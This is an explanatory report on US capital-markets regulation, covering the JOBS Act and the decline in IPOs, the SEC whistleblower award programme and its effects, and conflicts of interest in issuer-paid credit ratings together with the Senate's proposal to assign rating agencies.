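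The 2012 JOBS Act provides a better test, because Congress passed it mainly to revive IPOs. It let emerging growth companies show the SEC a draft of their IPO documents in confidence, sound out large investors before filing and publish fewer years of accounts, and it temporarily exempted them from audits of their internal controls. Michael Dambra, Laura Field and Matthew Gustafson estimated that the Act led to 21 additional IPOs a year, an increase of 25 percent. This is the strongest evidence that lighter rules can bring companies to the market, but the increase equals only a tenth of the earlier drop from 310 IPOs a year to 99.

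The increase was largest in biotechnology and pharmaceuticals, where a public filing can reveal valuable plans to competitors, so the chance to file confidentially may have mattered more than cheaper audits. Biotechnology shares were also rising steeply in 2013. The researchers allowed for market conditions, but that is hard to do fully for a single booming industry.

Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon found that accounting, legal and underwriting fees for IPOs did not fall under the JOBS Act, which suggests the Act did not work by making IPOs cheaper. Larger companies that the Act newly allowed to disclose less also sold their shares at a steeper discount to the price at which they then traded. Investors tend to pay less for shares in companies they know less about, so some of the relief from disclosure rules may have cost these companies more than it saved.

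### Share prices in 2002

If investors expected the Act to cost companies more than it was worth, share prices should have fallen as it became more likely to pass. Ivy Zhang found such a fall, and an early version of her study put it at about $1.4 trillion. That is too large to be a plausible estimate of compliance costs. At a discount rate of 10 percent, it implies costs of $140 billion a year, which would cover control audits at about 670,000 companies by the SEC's estimate of $210,000 a year each.

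Haidan Li, Morton Pincus and Sonja Rego found that prices rose instead, especially at companies that had done more to manipulate their earnings. The results differ partly because the market was volatile in July 2002. The S&P 500 fell by about 7 percent during the first week of Senate debate on the bill, then rose by almost 6 percent on July 24, when negotiators from both chambers agreed on the final text. A study that gives more weight to the debate than to the agreement will therefore tend to find that the Act harmed companies rather than helped them.

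Zhang used shares of foreign companies that did not trade in the United States to estimate how American shares would have moved without the Act. Leuz's objection about unrelated bad news applies to this method, because American accounting scandals and profit warnings would hurt American shares more than foreign ones, and the estimate would include that difference as a cost of the Act.

Kate Litvak's study is less vulnerable to this objection. She compared foreign companies that had listed in the United States, and so had to comply, with similar companies from the same countries that did not. Shares of the first group fell relative to the second when news suggested that the Act would apply to foreign companies. This is reasonable evidence that investors expected a net cost for foreign companies, many of which already had a regulator at home. It is weak evidence about American companies, whose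 investors had more to gain from better oversight after Enron.

### Mergers, private money and size

Craig Doidge, Andrew Karolyi and René Stulz found that by 2012 the United States had far fewer listed companies than would be expected from countries with similar wealth and institutions. Unusually frequent delistings accounted for about 46 percent of the shortfall and a lack of new listings for 54 percent. The delisting rate was high mainly because other companies bought listed ones. The researchers ruled out the reforms of the early 2000s as the cause because the gap had opened before them.

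Gao, Ritter and Zhu explain why a small company might now prefer a sale to an IPO. A start-up with a new medical device needs factories, regulatory staff and a sales force in many countries. It could raise money from shareholders and build these over several years, but a large manufacturer already has them and can sell the device at once. If products become obsolete faster than they used to, the start-up is worth more to the manufacturer than as an independent company. If they are right, small companies would avoid listing even if complying with the rules cost nothing.

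Companies could also raise money from private investors more easily. A 1996 law relaxed limits on private investment funds and on the sale of unlisted shares, just before the number of listed companies peaked. The JOBS Act, though meant to encourage companies to go public, made it easier to stay private. Previously, a company with more than $10 million in assets generally had to start reporting to the SEC once it had 500 shareholders on its register. The Act raised the threshold to 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who are not wealthy or professional investors.

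Large investors may also have lost interest in small companies. A fund with $10 billion that wants to put 1 percent of its money into each company must invest $100 million at a time, and many small companies are worth no more than that. The SEC cites research that lists this kind of pressure alongside regulation, the spread of index funds and reduced analyst coverage. Mondaq's summary of a 2024 report by the SEC's small-business office also gives mergers, regulatory costs and private equity as causes of the decline.

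Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu looked for companies bunching just below several regulatory thresholds based on public float between 1992 and 2018. They found bunching at three, mostly because companies borrowed money instead of selling shares. Using a model of how companies weigh the cost of a rule against the cost of staying small, they estimated that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median public company about 4.1 percent of its market value. The rules had more influence on whether private companies listed than on whether public ones left, but regulatory costs explained only about 7 percent of the fall in the number of public companies.

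The cost estimate is much larger than Dharmapala's results suggest, partly because it covers many rules besides the control audit. It also depends on the model's assumptions about how hard it is for a company to stay small. But the finding that compliance costs explain little of the decline is informative even for someone who distrusts the model, because it comes from a study that estimated a heavy burden.

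### The SEC's case for lighter rules

The research supports a modest version of the SEC's argument. Compliance costs pushed some small companies off public markets after 2002, and the JOBS Act probably brought some in. But the research gives little reason to expect a return to 1990s numbers. Ritter's count has stayed almost flat since early 2013, so a decade of JOBS Act exemptions may have helped stop the decline but has not reversed it.

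The 2026 proposal also offers new relief mainly to larger companies, which hardly responded to the Act in the study by Kamar and colleagues. Most newly listed companies already have up to five years without a control audit, so the saving would begin only in the sixth year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a saving of $210,000 a year from then on is worth about $1.3 million on the day of listing, compared with the roughly $7 million that a company raising $100 million in an IPO typically pays its underwriters. Companies with too much revenue for the JOBS Act exemption would benefit at once, but they can most easily afford the audit. The proposal also cuts other disclosures, so the total saving would be larger.

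The SEC calls the size and direction of the effect on companies' ability to raise money "difficult to predict", because investors who receive less information may demand a higher return. It also expects that some companies might keep their float below the new $2 billion threshold, as others once did at $75 million. HSF Kramer finds it hard to assess whether regulation contributed meaningfully to the decline.

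An increase in IPOs after the rule changes would not settle whether compliance costs had driven companies off US public markets. IPOs were already rising before the SEC proposed the changes, from 246 in 2024 to 374 in 2025, according to SEC figures reported by Mondo Visione. Many recent IPOs are of foreign companies with very low share prices, and Ritter attributes the growth in foreign listings in 2024 and 2025 to these companies. A fairer test would count only domestic operating companies and compare those that gain the new exemptions with those that do not.

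The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has made increasing the number of listings one of his main aims, under the slogan "Make IPOs Great Again". In *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (November 2026), A&O Shearman expects final versions of some of the rules in early 2027 but doubts that they would survive a change of administration. An exemption that the next SEC could withdraw gives a company less reason to list if it plans to be public for decades.

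## Paying and protecting whistleblowers

Auditors and inspectors have to look for false accounts, but the employees who prepare the accounts may already know they are false. Sarbanes-Oxley was meant to encourage these employees to speak up by protecting their jobs, and Dodd-Frank added financial rewards.

### Who finds fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds came to light at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started with shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004, leaving out those that judges dismissed or companies settled for less than $3 million. They then read about 800 news articles on each case to find who had set off its discovery. This was not always the person the press made famous. They credited Enron's exposure to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than to Sherron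 Watkins, the vice president who had warned the chairman about the accounts.

The company itself revealed the problem in about 30 percent of the cases, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. The table shows who exposed most of the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
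| Stock analysts | About 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose job includes looking for false accounts, together found fewer than a fifth of the frauds. Auditors also had a reason to keep quiet, since half of those that exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 percent of auditors whose client's fraud came out another way.

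Dyck and colleagues found their main evidence on rewards in the health care industry. Under the False Claims Act, a person who sues a company for defrauding the government can keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Health care companies get much of their revenue from government programs such as Medicare, so their employees have long had a chance of a reward. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent in other industries. The gap remained after controlling for other differences between industries, but the percentages imply only about 17 health care cases, and employees exposed seven of them. More employees may also know about false billing than about false accounts, which could explain part of the gap.

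In an earlier version of the paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) suggested extending such rewards to corporate fraud in general. Congress did so three years later.

### Protection in 2002, payment in 2010

| | Sarbanes-Oxley (2002) | Dodd-Frank (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Employees of listed companies who report to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress | People who report to the SEC |
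| Reward | None | 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, if sanctions exceed $1 million |
| Anonymity | Audit committees must accept anonymous complaints from employees | Anonymous tips through a lawyer |
| Where to complain of retaliation | Labor Department, within 180 days; federal court if it takes too long | Federal court, generally within six years |
| Remedy | Old job back, lost pay with interest, other losses | Old job back, double the lost pay with interest, legal costs |

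Legal protection achieved little at first. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it changed how often employees exposed frauds, though their data end two years after Sarbanes-Oxley passed. Richard Moberly, a law professor, found that among the first three years of retaliation complaints, employees won 3.6 percent of the cases that Labor Department investigators decided.

The law has since become more favorable to employees. Dodd-Frank extended the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint from 90 days to 180. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Murray v. UBS* that an employee must prove that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer meant to retaliate. The employer can still win by showing that it would have fired the person anyway.

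### From a tip to an award

Suppose a finance manager discovers that her company is recording sales that never happened. She can send the SEC a tip in her own name or anonymously through a lawyer. She must identify herself before the SEC pays her, but it has to keep her identity confidential.

SEC staff read the tip and decide whether to investigate. If the case ends in sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice on its website, and the manager has 90 days to claim an award. Staff recommend a decision, which she can contest before the commissioners make the final one. She can appeal to a federal court if they deny her an award, but not because she thinks 10 percent is too little.

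The SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claims* (2026) awarded three people about $110,000, $270,000 and $190,000 for one case. None had contested the staff's recommendation. The SEC blacked out the award percentages and anything that might identify the case.

An award is a share of the money the SEC collects, which can be far less than the sanctions it orders. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), one whistleblower who had saved investigators a great deal of time won an award but received no payment, because the SEC had not yet collected anything. Since December 2020 the SEC has normally paid the maximum of 30 percent if that comes to $5 million or less and there are no marks against the whistleblower, such as having taken part in the fraud. For larger awards, it considers how important the information was and how much the person helped.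 The SEC pays awards from a fund, financed by sanctions collected from violators, that held $318.5 million in September 2025.

The award has to outweigh the risk to the manager's career. Suppose she earns $200,000 a year, and the SEC would collect $20 million and give her 20 percent, or $4 million. If her employer fires her, she loses two years' pay and then earns $50,000 a year less for ten years, a total of $900,000. She has a 5 percent chance of an award. Her chance of losing her job is 50 percent if the company knows who reported it and 15 percent if she stays anonymous.

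| Situation | Expected award | Expected career loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No award, company knows | $0 | $450,000 | −$450,000 |
| Award, company knows | $200,000 | $450,000 | −$250,000 |
| Award, anonymous tip | $200,000 | $135,000 | +$65,000 |

On these figures, the award alone is not enough, and anonymity is worth more to her. Even 5 percent may overstate her chance of an award. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the SEC made awards to 48 people and received about 15,000 tips, not counting those from two people who sent thousands each. That is roughly one award for every 300 tips, although most of the awards were for tips from earlier years. An insider with documents has much better odds than the average tipster, but she may have to wait years for the money.

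### Effects on fraud and enforcement

Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested whether the prospect of awards deterred accounting fraud. Because Dodd-Frank covered all listed companies at once, they compared companies newly exposed to paid whistleblowers with companies that had faced them before 2010. The Companies in the second group had shares owned by the pension funds of states with their own False Claims Acts, which let employees sue over false accounts. Compared with that group, the newly exposed companies became an estimated 12 to 22 percent less likely to commit accounting fraud.

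This is the best evidence that the awards work, but researchers see only the frauds that are detected. The estimate depends on how well the method separates how often companies commit fraud from how often they are caught. Christine Wiedman and Chunmei Zhu also found that companies reported their finances less aggressively after Dodd-Frank, but aggressive reporting is often legal and a milder problem than fraud.

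Andrew Call, Gerald Martin, Nathan Sharp and Jaron Wilde studied cases in which the government punished companies for false accounts. When a whistleblower was involved, the government began proceedings sooner, companies and managers paid larger penalties, and guilty executives received longer prison sentences. More employees are likely to know about a large fraud, so the size of the frauds may explain part of the difference. Most of the cases also predate the SEC's awards, so the study does not show whether paying whistleblowers has any effect.

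The False Claims Act offers a better test of whether paying whistleblowers works. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos studied appeals court decisions that changed how much whistleblowers could expect to earn. Higher expected rewards led to more lawsuits, and a larger share of them settled. That share should have fallen if the money had mainly attracted people with weak claims.

Suits under that act can also save the government more than they recover. Whistleblower.law's *New Economic Study*, a law firm's summary of research by Jetson Leder-Luis, put the savings from health care cases at about ten times the settlements. He estimated that the government spent at most $108.5 million on all such cases in 2018. Leder-Luis could measure the savings because Medicare records what it pays for each treatment. The savings from an accounting fraud that a company gave up or never began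 are much harder to measure.

### What happens to whistleblowers

In Dyck and colleagues' sample of corporate frauds, employees hid their names in 45 percent of the cases they exposed. Of those who came forward openly, 82 percent said that the company had fired them, forced them to quit or significantly changed their duties. Many said that they would not do it again. These employees had decided that reporting was worth the risk, so those who kept quiet may have expected worse.

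The average successful whistleblower under the False Claims Act in that sample collected $46.7 million. The sample covers only large companies with large settlements, and most whistleblowers get much less. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* reports on interviews with people who had won such cases. According to Taxpayers Against Fraud's *Importance of Whistleblowers to Reducing Fraud* (2012), 22 of them were employees, and six reported divorces or other serious family strain. The group, which campaigns for whistleblowers, adds that colleagues are often a whistleblower's main circle of friends, so a person who reports fraud can lose colleagues and friends at once.

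Heese and Pérez-Cavazos tested whether the cost of losing a job keeps people silent. When a state raised its unemployment benefits, workers there stood to lose less money if they were fired, and they made more complaints to the federal workplace safety agency. The complaints concerned safety rather than accounts, and the agency pays no awards. Governments can therefore get more reports without offering rewards, by reducing what people stand to lose by speaking up.

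### Objections to paying for tips

Critics of the awards expected a flood of worthless tips, and the SEC does receive many. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips in 2025. The same two sent more than 14,000 in 2024 and nearly 7,000 in 2023, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025). Everyone else sent about 11,000 tips in each of the two earlier years and 15,000 in 2025. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people in 2025, but this does not stop people from sending useless tips without claiming an award. Whistleblower lawyers say that artificial intelligence is now causing a surge of tips, according to *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026).

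The findings of Dey and colleagues are only partly reassuring about the SEC's program, because they concern the False Claims Act. Under that act, an employee usually has to find a lawyer willing to risk time on a lawsuit, which filters out many weak claims. A tip to the SEC costs almost nothing, so it doesn't go through the same filter.

Companies also complain that rewards encourage employees to go to the government before managers have a chance to fix the problem. *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020), published by the Institute for Legal Reform, part of the business lobby the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, suggested paying no more than 10 percent to people who sue without first using their employer's reporting system. The SEC chose a milder incentive. It may pay more to people who report internally, and an employee who goes to the SEC within 120 days of telling the company keeps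 her place in line from the date she told the company.

Most whistleblowers seem to report to their employer anyway. In the pharmaceutical interviews, 18 of the 22 employees had tried to fix the problem internally first. But the companies are right that internal reports are valuable. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied records from a large provider of company hotlines and found that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements.

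A percentage award could also tempt an employee to wait while a fraud grows. If the money collected rises from $5 million to $20 million, a 20 percent award rises from $1 million to $4 million. But a colleague may report first, and the SEC cuts awards for unreasonable delay, as it did eight times in 2025. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* described a man who told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme but did not go to the SEC until its investigation was well under way. The SEC denied him an award, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision.

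A few whistleblowers receive most of the award money. In 2024 two people shared about $98 million of the $255 million that the SEC awarded, according to National Law Review (2024). Partway through fiscal year 2026, three of the 25 recipients had received nearly 90 percent of the $88 million awarded, while 14 had received less than $500,000 each, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Whistleblower Awards Reach Historic Low in Award Size*. The largest of these awards, more than $50 million, went to someone who gave the SEC important information early in an investigation of a company that had misled investors about one of its units, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026).

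The Institute for Legal Reform would cap awards under the False Claims Act at $15 million. It calculated that this cap would have saved the government at least $674 million in the ten largest cases over 25 years. The calculation assumes that all ten whistleblowers would have come forward for the smaller sum. That may be true of many employees, since $15 million would more than cover the finance manager's losses in the example. It is less certain for a senior executive, who has more to lose and often has the best evidence. The SEC cannot pay more than 30 percent of what it collects, so an award of $50 million means it collected at least $167 million.

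### Reporting inside the company and agreements to keep quiet

Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law. The company fired him before he had told the SEC, and he sued under Dodd-Frank. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because the law defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC. The SEC's rules had defined the term more broadly.

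An employee who reports only to managers must now rely on Sarbanes-Oxley. If the finance manager in the example lost two years' pay, she could recover $400,000 under that law, compared with $800,000 under Dodd-Frank, and would have 180 days to complain instead of six years. The ruling gives employees a reason to go to the SEC as soon as they speak to their managers, which is the opposite of what companies wanted. Digital Realty won the case, but the ruling may lead other employers to hear about problems later.

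Companies can also discourage reports through the contracts employees sign. SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids actions that impede people from contacting the SEC about possible violations, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC first used the rule against an employer in 2015, when KBR, an engineering company, paid $130,000. KBR had warned witnesses in its internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the interviews without permission from its lawyers. The SEC did not know of any employee whom the warning had stopped from reporting, but it did not need to find one to enforce the rule. The rule also covers agreements with clients. In 2024 a unit of JPMorgan Chase paid $18 million over agreements it had asked some clients to sign.

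Companies can easily comply with the rule by adding a sentence to their agreements saying that the employee may talk to the SEC. The rule does not stop an employer from paying a departing worker not to talk to journalists or investors, who between them exposed many of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied.

### Awards in 2025 and 2026

Awards fell sharply after 2023, a record year in which one person received $279 million, and recovered only partly in 2026. The table's figures come from National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* and the SEC's yearly reports.

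| Fiscal year | Tips | Money awarded | People awarded | SEC enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | About $600 million | 68 | 784 |
| 2024 | 25,000 | $255 million | 47 | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | $60 million | 48 | 456 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | $158 million | 65 | 348 |

The SEC also refused more claims, denying awards to 275 people in 2025. Mondaq's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Slow Amid Record Denials and Heightened Scrutiny* (2025) reported that 31 orders in a row between April and July had denied awards, the longest such run since the program began. Sadoudi's *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* (2026) put the share of claims granted in 2025 at 15.6 percent, down from 34.5 percent a year earlier. The SEC then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower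 Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

The SEC can deny a high share of claims without having become less generous, because anyone can claim an award after seeing a notice of a finished case, and the SEC rejects people whose tips its investigators never saw or used. Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office, who now represents whistleblowers, thought the agency was clearing a backlog of weak claims, according to Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026). Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, written for another law firm that represents whistleblowers, saw signs of a less generous approach but thought the program still had the SEC's strong support.

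National Law Review's *Recent SEC Whistleblower Award Denial Unnecessarily Risks Agency's Ability* criticized the SEC for refusing an award to a person who had revealed assets that a defendant was hiding after losing in court. The SEC can pay only for information that leads to a successful case, and this case was already over. But the rule discourages useful tips, and without them the SEC may never collect what a defendant owes.

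The fall in enforcement may matter more in the long run than the denials. The SEC obtained orders for $1.095 billion in 2026, or $860 million by National Law Review's count, which excludes money that defendants had already paid in other cases. Even if whistleblowers had contributed to every case and the SEC collected the full $860 million, it could award at most $258 million from its own cases, and the real amount will be far smaller. Awards usually come years after the tip, so most of the effect has yet to appear.

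Employees deciding whether to report will be affected sooner. The SEC brought 56 percent fewer actions in 2026 than in 2023. If that cut the finance manager's chance of an award from 5 percent to 2.2 percent, her expected award would fall from $200,000 to $88,000. That is less than the $135,000 career loss she would expect even if she stayed anonymous, so on money alone she would keep quiet.

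## Who pays and who picks the rating agency

Sarbanes-Oxley took the choice of auditor away from a company's managers and gave it to independent directors. No American law has made a similar change for credit ratings, where the seller of a bond still chooses the agency and pays its fee. In 2010 the Senate voted to take that choice away from sellers of mortgage securities and similar products, but the final law called for a study instead.

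### From investors to issuers

Rating agencies began by selling their opinions to investors. In 1909 John Moody published a book that graded most listed railroad bonds. His grades played no part in regulation, and he could have worked out most of them from public information, but investors took them seriously. In *The Value of Ratings*, Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2023) found that yields rose on bonds that Moody graded lower than their prices implied.

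Investors who bought ratings could pass them on to others, and by the 1960s photocopiers had made this easy. Borrowers also became more willing to pay for ratings after Penn Central, a large railroad, defaulted in 1970 and investors grew nervous about companies they had trusted. Moody's began charging bond issuers that year, and S&P did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. Economists disagree about which reason for the switch mattered most. The change benefited investors, since any of them could now see a rating for free.

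When the client pays for the rating and picks the agency, ratings can also become too generous in two ways. The agency may loosen its grades to please the client, or the client may ask several agencies for an opinion and buy the most favourable one. The second practice, called rating shopping, inflates published ratings even if every agency is honest.

### How shopping inflates honest ratings

Suppose a bond deserves an A. Each agency has a 50 percent chance of rating it A, a 25 percent chance of rating it one notch too high (A+) and a 25 percent chance of rating it one notch too low (A-). The agencies' errors are independent and average zero. The issuer gets ratings from three agencies and publishes only the highest.

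The published grade is too high if at least one of the three agencies errs upward, and too low only if all three err downward:

Chance too high = 1 − 0.75³ = 58 percent

Chance too low = 0.25³ = 2 percent

| Agencies asked | Published grade too high | Published grade too low | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Two | 44% | 6% | +0.38 notches |
| Three | 58% | 2% | +0.56 notches |

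Investors could correct for this if they knew how many agencies the issuer had asked, but they do not see the opinions it rejected.

Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp developed this idea in a 2009 model, showing that shopping matters more for complex products because agencies disagree more about them. If each agency in the example had a 10 percent chance of erring in each direction, asking three would inflate the grade by 0.27 notches on average instead of 0.56. Complexity may therefore help explain why ratings failed so badly on CDOs, the repackaged mortgage securities, and much less on ordinary corporate bonds.

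Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro modeled an agency that weighs the fee for a good rating against the damage to its reputation if the bond fails. Suppose the fee is $500,000 and a failure would cost the agency $20 million in later business. If the bond has a 1 percent chance of failing, inflating the rating costs $200,000 on average, so the agency gains by doing it. If the chance is 5 percent, it costs $1 million on average and the agency loses. The model therefore predicts more inflated ratings in booms, when failures are rare and more investors accept ratings without question. It also predicts that competition can make ratings worse, because a strict agency loses business to its rivals.

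One remedy is to pay agencies whether or not the issuer uses the rating. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required payment up front. This gives an agency less reason to please the client on that deal, though it may still want the client's future business. Issuers can still shop for ratings by paying three agencies and publishing only the best grade.

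### Did payment by issuers raise the grades?

S&P's switch to charging issuers in 1974 provides a good natural experiment, because Moody's was already charging them. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' grades for the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's grades were lower than Moody's before the switch, then rose until the difference disappeared. Anything that made bonds safer in those years should have raised both agencies' grades, so it cannot explain why S&P caught up.

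S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20 percent of a category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. This lowered the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving it $51,000 a year in 1974, or about $222,000 in 2010 money.

Jiang and colleagues found that S&P raised its grades only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or that had weaker credit. Pressure from clients is a likelier explanation than more accurate grading based on better information from paying issuers, because better information should have helped some other bonds too. The effect was modest, however, and corporate bonds in the 1970s came from many issuers, none of them vital to the agency.

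Mortgage securities put agencies under more pressure, since a few large banks brought most of the deals. John Griffin and Dragon Tang studied 916 CDOs rated by one of the top agencies. The agency's model calculated how much of each deal could receive a AAA grade, and analysts often allowed more. On a $1 billion deal, for example, the model might support $650 million of AAA bonds and the analysts might approve $750 million. The increases tended to be largest where the model allowed the least, and deals with larger increases later suffered worse downgrades. If the analysts had been correcting for something the model left out, the deals they favoured should not have done worse.

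Griffin and Tang also found that, within one agency, the staff who monitored CDOs after the sale judged them more accurately than the staff who rated new deals and were closer to the business side (summarized in Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Both groups had access to similar expertise, which suggests that the difference came from commercial pressure rather than ignorance.

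Matthias Efing and Harald Hau studied more than 6,500 ratings of structured products, which are securities backed by pools of loans. They found that agencies gave better ratings for similar risks to issuers who brought them more business. The bias was strongest in the boom before the crisis, as Bolton and colleagues' model predicts. Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan found that investors had noticed a problem. During the boom, mortgage securities from large issuers had to offer higher yields than similarly rated ones from small issuers, and their prices later fell further. The extra yield was too small to protect investors from those losses.

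### Agencies that investors pay

A few smaller agencies still charge investors. Jess Cornaggia and Kimberly Cornaggia compared Moody's with one of them, Rapid Ratings, and found that Moody's was slower to downgrade companies heading for default. Part of the difference may come from method, since Rapid Ratings computes its grades from financial statements, while Moody's tries to keep its grades stable and avoid reversing them. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared two agencies' grades for the same companies and found that the agency paid by issuers was more generous where it seemed to have more business at stake. That pattern is harder to explain by method alone.

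Xia also found that S&P's ratings became more responsive to risk once Egan-Jones, another agency paid by investors, began covering the same company. Investors probably wanted Egan-Jones to cover companies that were already attracting attention, so S&P might have looked harder at them anyway. If the result holds, competition from an agency that does not depend on the issuer helps, whereas competition among issuer-paid agencies can encourage issuers to shop for favorable ratings.

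Investors also have reasons to want generous ratings. Many face rules that limit how risky their bonds can be, so a fund manager seeking higher returns benefits when a high-yield bond has a safe rating. Fazeli (2020) reports in an unpublished draft, *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Subscribers also still share ratings with non-subscribers, which limits how much research investors' fees can pay for.

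The Progressive Policy Institute (2020), a think tank, argued that having issuers pay for ratings produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It pointed out that even among mortgage securities and CDOs issued before the crisis, bonds with better grades defaulted less often over ten years. This shows that the agencies ranked the bonds in the right order, but not that the grades were accurate. If 10 percent of AAA bonds, 20 percent of AA bonds and 40 percent of A bonds default, the order is correct, but AAA bonds still default far more often than their grade implies.

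### The Senate's assignment plan

Senators Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, proposed that issuers keep paying for ratings but no longer choose the agency. Their amendment to the Dodd-Frank bill would have created a board, supervised by the SEC, with a majority of its members representing investors. A bank that wanted a rating for a new structured product would apply to the board, which would assign one of its approved agencies. The board could consider each agency's past accuracy. The bank could still buy further ratings, but investors would always have one from an agency the bank had not picked.

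In the example above, the assigned rating would be right on average even if the bank shopped for two more. The agency would also have no reason to please the bank to get more assignments.

The Senate adopted the amendment on May 13, 2010, by 64 votes to 35. In the final law, negotiators from the two chambers replaced it with Section 939F, which gave the SEC two years to study the idea. After the study, the SEC had to set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", according to the SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011). This wording let the SEC decide whether to have a system at all. If it did set one up, it had to use the Senate's plan unless another system would serve investors and the public better.

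The SEC noted that the three largest agencies accounted for about 94 percent of outstanding structured-finance ratings, with S&P at 39 percent, Moody's at 34 and Fitch at 21. It asked the public to judge the plan and its alternatives by seven criteria from GAO: independence, accountability, competition, transparency, feasibility, market acceptance and oversight. These criteria can conflict. A lottery, for instance, is good for independence but gives an agency no reward for better work.

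SEC staff finished their report in December 2012, five months late. They had read 32 comment letters, six of them from rating agencies, according to JD Supra. They considered three options, according to the law firm Orrick. The SEC could assign agencies to deals, have them paid in another way that rewards accuracy, or strengthen an existing rule that makes a bank share its data on a deal with agencies it has not hired, so that they can publish their own opinions. The staff did not choose among them. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that they wanted more research first. According to the cover of the SEC's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012), the commissioners had "expressed no view" on the report.

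The staff recommended a roundtable, and the SEC held one on May 14, 2013. It has not proposed an assignment system since. Section 939F remains in the US Code, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §78o–9*, so a future SEC could adopt the plan without a new law.

### The 2014 conflict rules

In August 2014 the SEC instead completed rules it had first proposed in May 2011. Some of them addressed conflicts of interest, but issuers remained free to choose their agency.

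| Rule | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Staff who take part in sales or marketing, or are influenced by them, may not help set ratings or rating methods | Analysts who loosen a grade to win business |
| If an analyst leaves to work for a company involved in a rating, the agency must review that analyst's recent ratings of it | Analysts who hope for a job with a client |
| The agency must publish upgrades, downgrades and defaults in a standard form over one, three and ten years | Investors who cannot compare agencies' records |
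| Each rating must come with its main assumptions and a signed statement that other business did not influence it | Analysts who do not feel responsible for a grade |

These rules address an agency's wish to please its clients. But analysts who never speak to the sales staff, and the executives who set their budgets, still know that strict methods lose business.

The rules do much less about rating shopping, because an honest analyst's rating still goes unpublished if another agency's is higher. Inside Mortgage Finance's undated article *SEC Rule Ineffective Against Rating Shopping, CRAs Standing Firm on Rating Methodologies* reported that Morningstar's rating business thought shopping was "alive and well". Morningstar competed with the large agencies, so it had a reason to complain, but it also said that agencies had not yet lowered their standards.

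### Objections to assignment

The Structured Finance Association (2021), a trade group for the securitization industry, advised strongly against assignment. It argued that the system would replace one conflict of interest with another, give the government control of an important market, reduce competition and lower the quality of service. A board would affect what companies pay to borrow, and its judgement would replace that of many different investors.

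The Reason Foundation, a free-market group, accepted in a letter to the SEC that assigning agencies to issuers would stop ratings shopping and agencies' need to market themselves to issuers. It worried that junior staff at the assigning body might favour firms where they hoped to work. This risk is real but smaller than the present conflict of interest, since an employee hoping for a future job has less at stake than an agency whose income depends on the client. Choosing agencies by lottery would remove most of the employee's discretion.

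The loss of competition is a more serious objection. An agency that gets its share of work by lottery can cut costs without losing clients. A board could give more work to accurate agencies, but it would need years to learn which ones they were. AAA bonds should almost never default, so a careless agency and a careful one might both have spotless records through a long boom. The board could judge the agencies' methods instead, but it would then be deciding how to rate bonds, which is the kind of government control critics fear.

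Assignment could also make investors trust ratings more, because they might think the government stood behind a rating from an agency it had picked. A fund that relied on such ratings might do less checking of its own. When Congress ordered the study, it asked the SEC to examine this effect on investors' trust.

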